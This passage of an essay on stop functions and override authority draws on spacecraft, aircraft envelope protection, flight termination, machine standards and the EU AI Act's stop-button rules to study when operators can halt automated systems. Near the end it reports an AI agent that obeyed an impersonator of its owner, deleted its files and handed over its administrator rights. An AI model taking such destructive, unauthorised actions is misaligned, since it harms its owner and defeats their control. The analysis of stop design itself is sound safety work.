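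In April 2004 JPL sent new software to both of its Mars rovers. The shutdown routine now waited only a limited time for the file system. If the shutdown still could not finish, a hardware alarm clock forced the electronics off and on again, though at night they stayed off until sunrise. The software entered crippled mode automatically after multiple resets. Operators could also make that mode permanent, whereas the original command had to be sent again each time the power went off.

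The engineers did not include a fixed limit on the file system's memory in the update, although Reeves and Neilson consider that change correct in hindsight. The limit might have exposed other untested behaviour, and testing it thoroughly would have delayed the rest of the update. Instead, operators monitored the free memory and were to stop all science and engineering work if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

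Software updates can also undo a repair of this kind. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes a ground test on one of a pair of Sun-observing spacecraft. Engineers simulated a fault in the onboard clock, and a software bug left the craft unresponsive. They fixed the bug and the test succeeded, but they did not run it again because they had not classed it as a core test. Later software releases exposed the original flaw again, and nobody noticed until another team used the test to check a simulator.

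### Inability and refusal

A system refuses an order when it could carry the order out but one of its rules or goals selects a different action. It can refuse without having any aim of its own, as a component in IBM's architecture does when it rejects a request because it conflicts with a policy. A system is unable to obey when no working path leads from the order to its effect. Spirit was still running 50 minutes after its operators ordered it to stop, but that result alone doesn't show that it was resisting them.

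The evidence suggests that Spirit was unable to obey the shutdown order. The rover's own low-power response failed to shut it down, just as the operators' commands had, so the source of the order made no difference. The rover still carried out other commands, including the one for the beep that revealed it was on, and the shutdown order worked once the file system was bypassed. The distinction between inability and refusal is less clear within the rover, because a lock, working as designed, denied the shutdown routine access and so kept the whole rover from shutting down.

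The operators had to act before they had most of this evidence. On the evening of day 20 they knew that shutdowns were failing and the batteries were draining, but they did not know why. Operators in that position need a path that works whether the system is unable to carry out commands or rejects them, because they may not have time to find out which.

Spirit had only parts of such a path. Hardware received the crippled command, but the software still had to read the bits and act on them, so the command would have failed if the software had ignored them. Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without this command. The battery circuit worked without the software, but it responded to the state of the batteries, not to commands. The alarm clock added in April handles a shutdown that gets stuck, but not one that the software never starts.

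A direct connection from the radio to the power switch would close these gaps, but cutting all power to a spacecraft also turns off its receiver, so it cannot receive further commands. Spirit's operators could switch the rover off without losing it because its mission clock kept running on battery power and sunlight could start the rover again. A shutdown that bypasses the software needs a restart that bypasses it too. Otherwise, operators will lose control of the spacecraft the first time they use this last resort.

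## Override: protections that overrule the person at the controls

On many modern aircraft, the flight computers can withhold what the pilot asks for. The pilot's order reaches the computers and they could carry it out, but they apply a rule that puts a different action first. Spirit, by contrast, had partly lost commandability, and its operators waited hours to learn whether an order had worked, whereas an airline pilot sees the result of every control movement at once.

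### Hard limits and soft limits

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, bank angles, loads and angles of attack within which it can fly safely. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Engineers express load in g, multiples of the force of gravity, and the usual design limit for an airliner is 2.5 g. Flight envelope protection keeps the aircraft inside these limits. Its most advanced forms depend on fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces.

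A hard limit is one that the pilot cannot exceed. On a fly-by-wire Airbus, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets only the most that the software allows. A soft limit is one that the pilot can exceed, but against resistance. On Boeing's 777, according to Aviation Today (1999), warnings go off and the controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot about to hit a mountain can still pull 5 g.

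*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, compared the two designs in flight. Test pilots flew simulated escapes from terrain in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage. Pilots reached the target pull-out sooner and more consistently in the Airbus because they could pull the stick all the way back without fear of stalling or overstressing the aircraft. In the 777, they had to use skill to hold the aircraft near its limit.

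That skill can fail in an emergency. American Airlines flight 965, which had conventional controls, flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. According to a calculation in the accident report, which Rogers quotes, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point where it first struck if the pilots had held the nose at exactly the best angle. Protection also helps crews who have not noticed a problem. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 whose crew did not notice it losing speed on its approach to Paris in 2012. The protection came on, and the incident caused no damage.

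The pilots who ran the comparison still preferred soft limits. They called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility that a pilot might need performance that the software doesn't allow. Some evidence supports their view. Regulations require an airliner's structure to hold at least 50% more than the load at the 2.5 g limit, and a lighter aircraft can withstand more g. Rogers estimates that the structure of an A320 that takes off at 169,750 pounds carries about 424,000 pounds at 2.5 g, or 637,000 with the safety margin. Once the aircraft has burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds, it would reach the higher figure only at 4.9 g, but the software would still limit it to 2.5 g.

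In a simulated recovery of a Boeing 727 from a steep dive, the load peaked between 3.5 and 4 g. The aircraft lost over 5,000 feet and levelled out less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With a 2.5 g limit, it would have lost significantly more height and might have hit the ground.

Rogers argues more broadly that a hard limit replaces the pilot's errors with the designer's. The F-16 fighter had hard limits, but its designers had not predicted a type of deep stall that pilots later met in flight. The computers did not allow enough control movement to recover, so pilots had to eject until a later change gave them a manual override. At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. The software allowed reverse thrust and other braking only when it sensed weight on both wheels, and by then too little runway remained to stop.

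A protection can also work against a pilot in conditions its designers had in mind. In February 2001 an Iberia A320 was landing at Bilbao when a downdraft hit it at about 50 feet. FlightGlobal reported that the protection overrode the pilot's nose-up command because it had detected a stalling angle of attack. The aircraft struck the runway at about 1,200 feet a minute and its nosewheel collapsed. According to *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001*, the aircraft was damaged beyond repair, and the angle of attack was "actually never very high". The system probably would not have predicted a high angle if both pilots had not pulled their sticks at the same time. Abandoning the landing earlier might also have saved the aircraft, so the protection was only one of the causes.

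These cases do not show that either design is safer overall. Accident reports record the flights on which a protection did harm, but many of the flights it saved probably went unreported. The industry accepts both designs. SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) sets out a safety recommendation that new aircraft have protection "using hard or soft limits". The choice may depend on the controls. Rogers mentions unpublished research suggesting that rising resistance works poorly on a small sidestick like Airbus's. The compromise in Rogers's paper is a hard limit with a cut-out switch the pilot can reach instinctively.

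### Qantas flight 72: one bad source

A hard limit works properly only if its measurements are accurate. The Airbus A330 therefore has three air data units, each of which provides its own value for the angle of attack. The flight computers normally checked all three values against one another and used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead.

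On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board when one of its air data inertial reference units began to send intermittent wrong values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. It marked the wrong values as valid. The flight control computers could filter out a single spike, but not a second one that came 1.2 seconds after the first, when the stored value expired. About two minutes after the trouble began, false angle-of-attack spikes got through this filter, and the computers commanded the nose down as if the wing were close to stalling.

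The captain immediately pulled back on the stick. Flight recorder data in the full ATSB report show that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, and the captain climbed back after the aircraft had lost 690 feet. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, though less violently.

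Each time, the crew regained control because the false command ended, not because they had defeated the protection. After the second dive, the flight controls switched to Airbus's "alternate law", a backup mode with fewer protections, and stayed in it. The captain flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport, relying on the standby instruments and the first officer's display, while false stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding. Maintenance staff in Sydney suggested switching off one of the flight computers, but this did not stop the warnings.

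The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path, and the flaw was rare enough to meet the certification standard for a failure of that severity. Airbus still redesigned the calculation. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), wrong data from any one of the three units can no longer affect it.

### Lufthansa flight 1829: two bad sources outvote a good one

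Wrong data from two units was still a danger. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing away from Bilbao. At about 19,500 feet, where the air was −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. Their readings stayed at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to the interim report by the German accident investigators, BFU (2015).

Those readings did no harm at first. But the protection comes on at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and the aircraft was accelerating. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the angle the system had calculated. The protection came on at once and commanded the nose down.

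Lowering the nose should reduce the angle of attack until it no longer triggers the protection. With the sensors frozen, the measured angle could not fall, so the nose-down command continued. The descent also increased the aircraft's speed, which further lowered the angle that triggered the protection. The third sensor was working, but the computers used the first two as long as those agreed with each other. A minute into the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor's data because it differed too much from the others.

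The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds he said the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled out at 27,000 feet, but the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep it there.

The crew's handbook had no procedure for this. They reset two computers and then, at the suggestion of technicians on the ground, switched off the air data unit connected to the good sensor. Neither step helped. The technicians then concluded from the readings that the other two sensors might have frozen, and suggested switching off one of the units connected to those sensors. The crew did so 55 minutes after the trouble began, and the flight controls dropped into alternate law, which stopped the protection. The captain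 no longer had to pull, and the autopilot worked again.

The crew had disabled the protection by cutting off the data it needed, but a direct switch would have been quicker. Rogers had pointed out 15 years earlier that the 777 had a guarded switch to shut off its main flight computers, while the Airbus design had no similarly easy way to bypass its own. Rogers also mentioned an aircraft on which lightning had welded both angle-of-attack sensors in place, so designers had some warning that sensors could fail together. In December 2014 Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened, and warned that even holding the stick fully back might not stop the dive. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day.

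### The 737 MAX: an override that started the next command

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override MCAS, the automatic function involved in two fatal crashes, whenever it acted. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, software that tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to give the pilot the required feel, not to enforce a limit. But like an envelope protection, it moved the nose without a command from the pilot when a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

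FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, describes the original version of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. Each activation could tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes about nine seconds. Either pilot could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

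Suppose a faulty sensor is stuck at a high value, and the pilot reverses 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement. The stabilizer moves 2.5 degrees from its starting position, then back to 1. The next activation takes it to 3.5, and the one after to 4.5. MCAS added the same amount each time, wherever the stabilizer was. Eventually pulling on the column is not enough, because the column moves only the elevator, a smaller surface that cannot counteract a badly tilted stabilizer. A pilot could avoid this by reversing every movement in full, but would have to keep doing it.

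Stopping a segment of the Xerox worm led to a replacement. MCAS had a similar flaw, in that the pilot's correction allowed it to issue the next nose-down command.

Two cutout switches between the pilots could end the cycle by disabling the motor that MCAS used. On the flight before the first crash, the crew of the same aircraft had the same kind of trouble, used these switches and continued safely to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could cope.

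On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Recorders from both aircraft showed that the crews could not manage the stabilizer's movement together with the many warnings and other effects of a single failed sensor. The crews could override the stabilizer's movement, but only if they diagnosed the problem correctly under pressure and in very little time.

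### Limits on what an automatic protection may do

Boeing's redesign, as the FAA describes it, amounts to four rules that designers could apply to other automatic protections.

The protection should compare its sensors and do nothing if they disagree. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off, with an alert to the crew, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but little is lost by switching MCAS off, because tests showed that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall was acceptable with or without it. However, the Lufthansa flight exposed a weakness in this check, since two sensors frozen 0.4 degrees apart would pass it.

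A protection should also act only once for each event. MCAS can now activate again only after the measured angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. The pilot's switches no longer reset it. If the pilot uses them while MCAS is moving the stabilizer, MCAS pauses and may then continue, but its total nose-down movement cannot exceed one full command. In the earlier example, a stuck sensor would produce at most 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement, however often the pilot intervened.

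A protection should have only as much authority as the pilot can counter. MCAS now stops moving the stabilizer while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The original design limited each command, but several permitted commands could add up to more than the pilot could counter.

Finally, safety should not depend on how fast the crew react. The FAA required this for any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. Its review had found another very unlikely computer fault that would have required the pilots to act quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down false stabilizer commands. The new design has to contain most of an automation error itself, instead of relying on the pilots to do so.

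These rules suit MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. The third rule is harder to apply to stall protection on an Airbus. If the pilot could always overpower that protection, it would be a soft limit and would no longer guarantee that a frightened pilot cannot stall the aircraft by pulling back too hard.

### Murphy and Woods's rule for robots

In 2009 two engineers, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University, proposed replacing the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with a general rule for machines that protect themselves. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

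Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-protection, which seems right for an operator. Murphy and Woods objected that robots could not apply the laws, because they could not reliably recognise people or interpret a situation, and that the laws made the robot responsible for safety, when that responsibility belongs to the people who build and use it. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) gives their alternative laws. People may deploy a robot only if the human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. A robot's response to a person must suit that person's role, so it might ignore a hacker completely. The robot must also have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as this allows "smooth transfer of control" and does not conflict with the first two of these laws.

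A transfer of control is a handover between the automation and a person, in either direction. The Lufthansa crew's handover was very rough because the protection pushed the nose down just as the co-pilot took over from the autopilot.

Murphy and Woods complained that many expensive robots had too little self-protection. Someone driving a bomb-disposal robot from a distance has a delayed and limited view and may be tired or under stress. Leaving all the robot's safety to that person, they wrote, is like expecting an astronaut to ask mission control for permission to duck. Their remedy was guarded motion, a technique that dates from the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but its software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting an obstacle or going too fast. This is a soft limit, because the person can override it with an explicit order.

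They also conceded that people in some roles might not always have complete control. When there is very little time to react, it may be right that a pilot cannot override some commands from an aircraft's envelope protection. Designers should identify such situations in advance and decide who will be in control.

The rule works well in Woods's own example, a robot at the edge of a ledge. Nobody wants the robot to drive off, Woods said, unless a human needs it to. If an operator steers it forward without having seen the drop, guarded motion stops it. If she wants it to go over, perhaps because it is carrying a bomb away from a crowd, she gives an explicit order and it goes. The same order lets her keep driving if the sensor has misread a shadow as a ledge.

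The aviation cases add some conditions. The robot has to report why it stopped, or she may push the joystick harder, as the Lufthansa co-pilot kept pulling. Her order also has to stay in effect, because if the guard came back on after every few centimetres of movement, she would have to keep overriding it, as the 737 pilots did. And the robot should accept the order only from someone entitled to sacrifice the robot.

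A moving robot leaves its operator less time to step in. Suppose it is moving at one metre a second towards a ledge 1.5 metres away. Its camera picture takes half a second to reach the operator, she takes a second to react, and her order to stop takes another half-second to arrive. The robot would travel two metres in that time and go over the ledge, so it has to brake by itself. An order to go forward, sent before she could see the ledge, may also arrive just after the robot stops. The robot should not treat that order as permission to drive over the ledge. It can safely wait for a new order that she gives after seeing the ledge.

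At the rate the Iberia A320 was descending when it hit the runway, an aircraft falls 50 feet in two and a half seconds, which is too little time for a pilot to find out why the nose is not coming up and correct it. Murphy and Woods's concession would allow the protection to override the pilot in such a case, but on the Iberia flight the override contributed to the loss of the aircraft. Their rule requires designers to decide beforehand who should prevail, but it does not specify who. The right choice depends on whether pilots or sensors are more often wrong in that situation, and on how much harm each kind of error does.

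A protection that wrongly overrides the pilot can cause harm even if it returns control quickly. Qantas flight 72 responded to its captain again after about two seconds, but by then the dive had thrown people against the ceiling. If a protection can override the pilot even briefly, designers also have to limit how sharply it can move the aircraft.

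## The stop function: working whenever ordered and never otherwise

Most machines on the ground, unlike aircraft in flight, can stop safely, and their operators depend on this when everything else has failed. The stop function is everything that takes the system from an order to stop to a state of rest, including the person who gives the order, the wiring or network that carries it, and the brakes or switches that put it into effect. Operators want it to work every time an authorized person gives the order. They also want no spurious stops, meaning stops that no authorized person ordered and no hazard required.

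These demands conflict, because anything that makes a stop easier to trigger in an emergency tends to make it easier to trigger by mistake or as a prank. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Near Boston, in February 2026, an escalator caught a man's shirt, and for more than 20 minutes riders walked past him without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The local authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

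### Two error rates and three channels

Engineers often send a stop order over several channels, each with its own receiver, wiring and switch. Suppose a machine has three independent channels. On each run, each channel has a 1% chance of missing an order and a 1% chance of signalling a stop that nobody ordered. The stop function's error rates depend on how many channels must signal a stop before the machine stops.

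If any one channel can stop the machine, an order fails only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But a false signal from any channel also stops the machine, and the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three channels must agree, the chance of a false stop is one in a million, but the machine misses about 3% of orders.

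With a majority rule, two of the three channels must agree. An order then fails only if at least two channels miss it, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of a spurious stop is the same. Both failures are therefore more than 30 times less likely than with a single channel.

The last two columns of the table assume 10,000 runs, with an order to stop in 100 of them.

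| Channels needed to stop the machine | Chance of missing an order | Chance of a spurious stop | Expected missed orders | Expected spurious stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% | 0.0001 | 294 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03 | 3 |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% | 3 | 0.01 |

The right rule depends on how much harm each error does. For an industrial saw, 294 short interruptions may be acceptable if the saw almost never misses an order to stop. For a rocket, where a stop destroys the vehicle, the same rule would waste about 3% of launches. Spurious stops can also lead to missed orders later, because people who have to restart a machine every day may be tempted to disconnect whatever keeps stopping it.

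All these figures assume that the channels fail independently, but real ones often share a power supply, a software bug or a maintenance crew. On the Lufthansa flight, ice froze two of the three sensors, so the majority was wrong. Suppose a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that disables all three at once. That cause alone would make the machine miss 0.1% of orders under every rule. Where any one channel is enough to stop the machine, the miss rate would rise about a thousand times, from 0.0001% to about 0.1%. Under the majority rule, it would rise about four times, from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Adding more channels of the same kind cannot bring either figure below 0.1%, though adding a channel of a different kind might.

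The stop function also depends on people. Redundant channels may all rely on the same person to give the order, and the redundancy doesn't help if that person never gives it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms reached the control room, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The release of toxic gas killed four workers.

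### Flight termination

Large rockets carry a flight termination system because a rocket that goes off course can fall on people. Some systems shut down the engines, and others set off charges that tear open the fuel tanks.

Rocket Lab lost its first Electron rocket to a spurious stop on 25 May 2017. Four minutes after lift-off, at 224 kilometres, ground equipment briefly lost contact with the rocket, and safety officials followed standard procedure and ended the flight. The company found that a contractor had misconfigured the equipment and that the rocket was on course for orbit, SpaceNews reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), the investigation took two months and covered more than 25,000 channels of data.

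The officials treated silence as a failure, as the heartbeat monitor did with the payment service. They had a better reason, since nobody can tell where an untracked rocket will come down. But Rocket Lab's own receivers showed a healthy flight. If the procedure had required both sets of equipment to lose contact before officials ended the flight, Electron would have kept flying.

In July 2011, officials at Vandenberg in California destroyed an unarmed Minuteman missile after it began to fly east over land instead of west over the Pacific and its guidance data gave conflicting directions. They could not confirm whether anyone was underneath. The 737 MAX's revised MCAS, by contrast, switches itself off when its sensors disagree. Both choices are reasonable, because the plane can fly without MCAS, whereas a missile that may be heading inland becomes more dangerous the longer officials wait.

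Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. In a 2023 article on flight termination for the magazine Aerospace America, science journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan describes the worst accident of this kind, the crash of a Chinese Long March 3B near a village in February 1996. The rocket had a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds.

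A stop command can be carried out without stopping the vehicle immediately, as happened with SpaceX's Starship on 20 April 2023. A little over two minutes into its first full test flight, the rocket began to tumble. SpaceX said that its onboard safety system "automatically issued a destruct command" and fired all the detonators as expected, but that there was an "unexpected delay" before the vehicle broke up. The rocket kept tumbling in one piece for about 40 seconds. Elon Musk, the company's head, said that the system took far too long to rupture the tanks, that thicker air lower down had probably helped to destroy the vehicle, and that the charges needed a much longer detonating cord. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. US regulators included the termination system in a list of 63 corrective actions and would not permit another launch until SpaceX had dealt with them.

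SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* quotes an email in which the FAA passed on SpaceX's first report, that the system had "activated as intended". That was true of the detonators. A test that checked only as far as the detonators would have counted the flight as a success, so a miss rate means little unless the test continues until the hazard has ended.

Starship's system acted without a person, as many such systems now do. A human operator typically needs three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, according to a NASA manager whom O'Callaghan interviewed, while an onboard computer needs milliseconds. The computer can also keep monitoring the flight after the rocket passes over the horizon. In January 2023 an Electron carried software of this kind that NASA had developed for any launch company to use. Such software does not depend on a ground receiver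 like the one that ended the first Electron flight. But it also removes the person who might have noticed that the data were wrong, so a fault in the onboard software or sensors can destroy a good rocket before anyone can intervene.

### What machine standards ask

The main international standard for emergency stops on machinery is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (third edition, 2015). It requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must always be available and override every other function in every operating mode, except that it must not disable other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A magnetic clamp, for example, may have to stay on so that it does not drop its load.

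Once someone has triggered the stop, it must hold until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may have any effect on the stopped operations. The reset itself must not start the machine, only allow it to be started again. The manager program that restarted the payment service would break this rule.

The standard also says that the person at the button should not have to consider the consequences of pressing it. Designers have to consider them beforehand and make sure that the stop creates no additional hazards and needs no further action. This removes a reason to hesitate and so lowers the rate of missed orders. The standard allows for measures against accidental presses, such as a shroud around the button, but does not require a check on who is pressing it. A factory can usually accept that, because strangers do not normally reach the machine and an unnecessary stop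 means only some lost production.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop. The industrial controls maker Schneider Electric describes category 0 as the immediate removal of power from the parts that move the machine. In category 1, the power stays on while the machine brings itself to a halt, then goes off. Category 2 is a controlled halt with the power left on throughout. According to *Stop Category*, a reference page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, category 2 is for changes of operating mode, not emergencies. This is probably because a machine with power can start moving again if its controls are faulty.

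A category 0 stop has the fewest parts that can fail, but a heavy saw blade keeps spinning after its motor loses power. A Schneider Electric manual warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has coasted to a stop. A category 1 stop can stop the blade much sooner by using the motor as a brake, but it depends on the motor's controls, which may be the part that has failed.

In a process plant, cutting the power immediately can cause the accident that the stop was meant to prevent. Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat, and an electric pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. If an operator cuts all the power, the reaction continues without cooling. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction, and the pressure may build until the vessel bursts. The operator has to close the valves that feed the reaction first, keep the cooling running until the contents are stable,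 and only then turn off the pump. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Under US law, a federal court that halts an operation because of an imminent danger must still let the work end "in a safe and orderly manner".

Plants have a separate layer of sensors, logic and valves, called the safety instrumented system, that carries out the sequence when a reading crosses a set limit. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. Designers can do this by choosing the position each valve takes without power, for example by using one spring to shut the fuel valve and another to open the cooling valve. A power cut is then not dangerous in itself, but only because someone worked out the sequence in advance and built it into the hardware.

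A stopped system may still need something to keep it stopped. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and turned off the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. They believed this was safe, but the air pressure leaked away over the following hours. The train then rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

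Software has the same difficulty. An AI agent told to stop may have taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another, and it may have scheduled tasks for other programs to carry out later. Perez points out that a clean stop has to resolve each of these in turn.

### Telling an entitled order from an attack

Anyone who can forge a stop order can shut a system down, so many systems have to check where an order came from. Morris had his worm ignore one in seven replies to guard against forged ones. Legitimate operators have a better method, authentication, in which the order carries proof of its origin.

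A digital signature is a common way to authenticate a stop order. The operator's console uses a secret key to compute a number from the text of the order. The receiving system holds a matching public key, which can verify the number but cannot produce it. The order also names the system it is for and carries a time or serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again a week later.

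Every check also gives a genuine order another way to fail. The key may have expired, the system's clock may be wrong, or the outage that made the stop necessary may also have taken down the login service. How strict the check should be depends on how much harm a false stop would do. An escalator's stop button needs no check. In a refinery, a needless shutdown is expensive and carries its own risks. California divided the authority over refinery shutdowns after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

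Requiring several approvers reduces forgery, just as voting reduces false signals, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose three managers can authorise a stop. Each has a 5% chance of being out of reach in an emergency, and a 1% chance of having an account that an intruder controls. If one manager is enough, the chance that nobody can give the order is about 0.01%, but an intruder has about a 3% chance of being able to give it. If two must agree, the intruder's chance falls to 0.03%, but the chance that too few managers are available rises to 0.7%. Shared causes also matter here, because a single network failure can cut off all three managers and a single fraudulent email may deceive all of them.

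Waiting for a second approver also takes time. A company could let any one manager pause the system for an hour and require two for anything longer. A forged order would then stop the system for only an hour, and in a real emergency a manager could pause it without waiting for a second signature.

An AI agent may obey an order without authenticating it. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights to the stranger. If it had only shut down, the owner could have started it again. The deletion and the transfer did the lasting damage, and neither was needed to stop the agent. A system that separates stopping from such actions can reasonably accept a stop order on weaker evidence that it is genuine.

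Security software has to resist being switched off, because an intruder will want to disable anything that might raise the alarm, and may be using a stolen administrator account. Some products for companies therefore refuse any request to switch off that comes from the computer itself, whatever rights the user has there. Instead, an administrator acting for the owner signs in to a central console with separate credentials and exempts one computer for a limited time, such as a few hours. A technician at that computer can then turn the protection off and look for a fault. When the time runs out, the protection comes back on automatically, and the console keeps a record of who granted the exemption.

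This design resists the person at the keyboard without resisting the owner, which seems to be what the conflict between robustness and control calls for. However, it depends on a working console, and a computer that has lost its network connection cannot receive an exemption. An authorized technician may then have to wait to repair it. This is worse when the lock protects the faulty part itself.

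### A stop button and tamper resistance in the same law

The European Union's AI Act requires both properties of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes software for screening job applicants and safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires the system to be robust against errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans, and resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance.

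Like the definitions of integrity and maintainability, the two articles are compatible as written, but a running system needs some check to distinguish the overseer from an intruder. An intruder can interrupt the system if the check is too lax, and the overseer's order may fail if it is too strict. The articles set no target for either error rate.

Perez also finds that the Act does not define a safe state, specify what evidence should lead an overseer to press the button, or give any public authority power over the button. A company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, but the company makes that judgement itself. The Act's preamble adds the useful principle that the system itself should not be able to override its built-in constraints.

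Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

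### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how often a stop happens in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He set 80 aside to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers.

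The models coded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed these questions before the coding began. He wrote the rules for settling disagreements after previewing 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set. He settled the disputed cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself.

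AI was central in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of those (about 80%) nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. The 972 therefore include an incident in which a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back to its patrol, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Of the 241 incidents with a stop, 76 ended because a company withdrew or suspended the system, 58 through a government agency's order and 41 through a court. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in another 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32. Systems that acted over many steps with little supervision were stopped more often (32%) than simple tools (18%).

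In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among the most autonomous systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

These numbers are rougher than they look. The two models' labels matched in about 80% of incidents for what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% for feasibility. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. The large share of legal gaps also depends on his decision to code deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as lacking a legal remedy, although he accepts that no technology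 can reliably screen such material beforehand.

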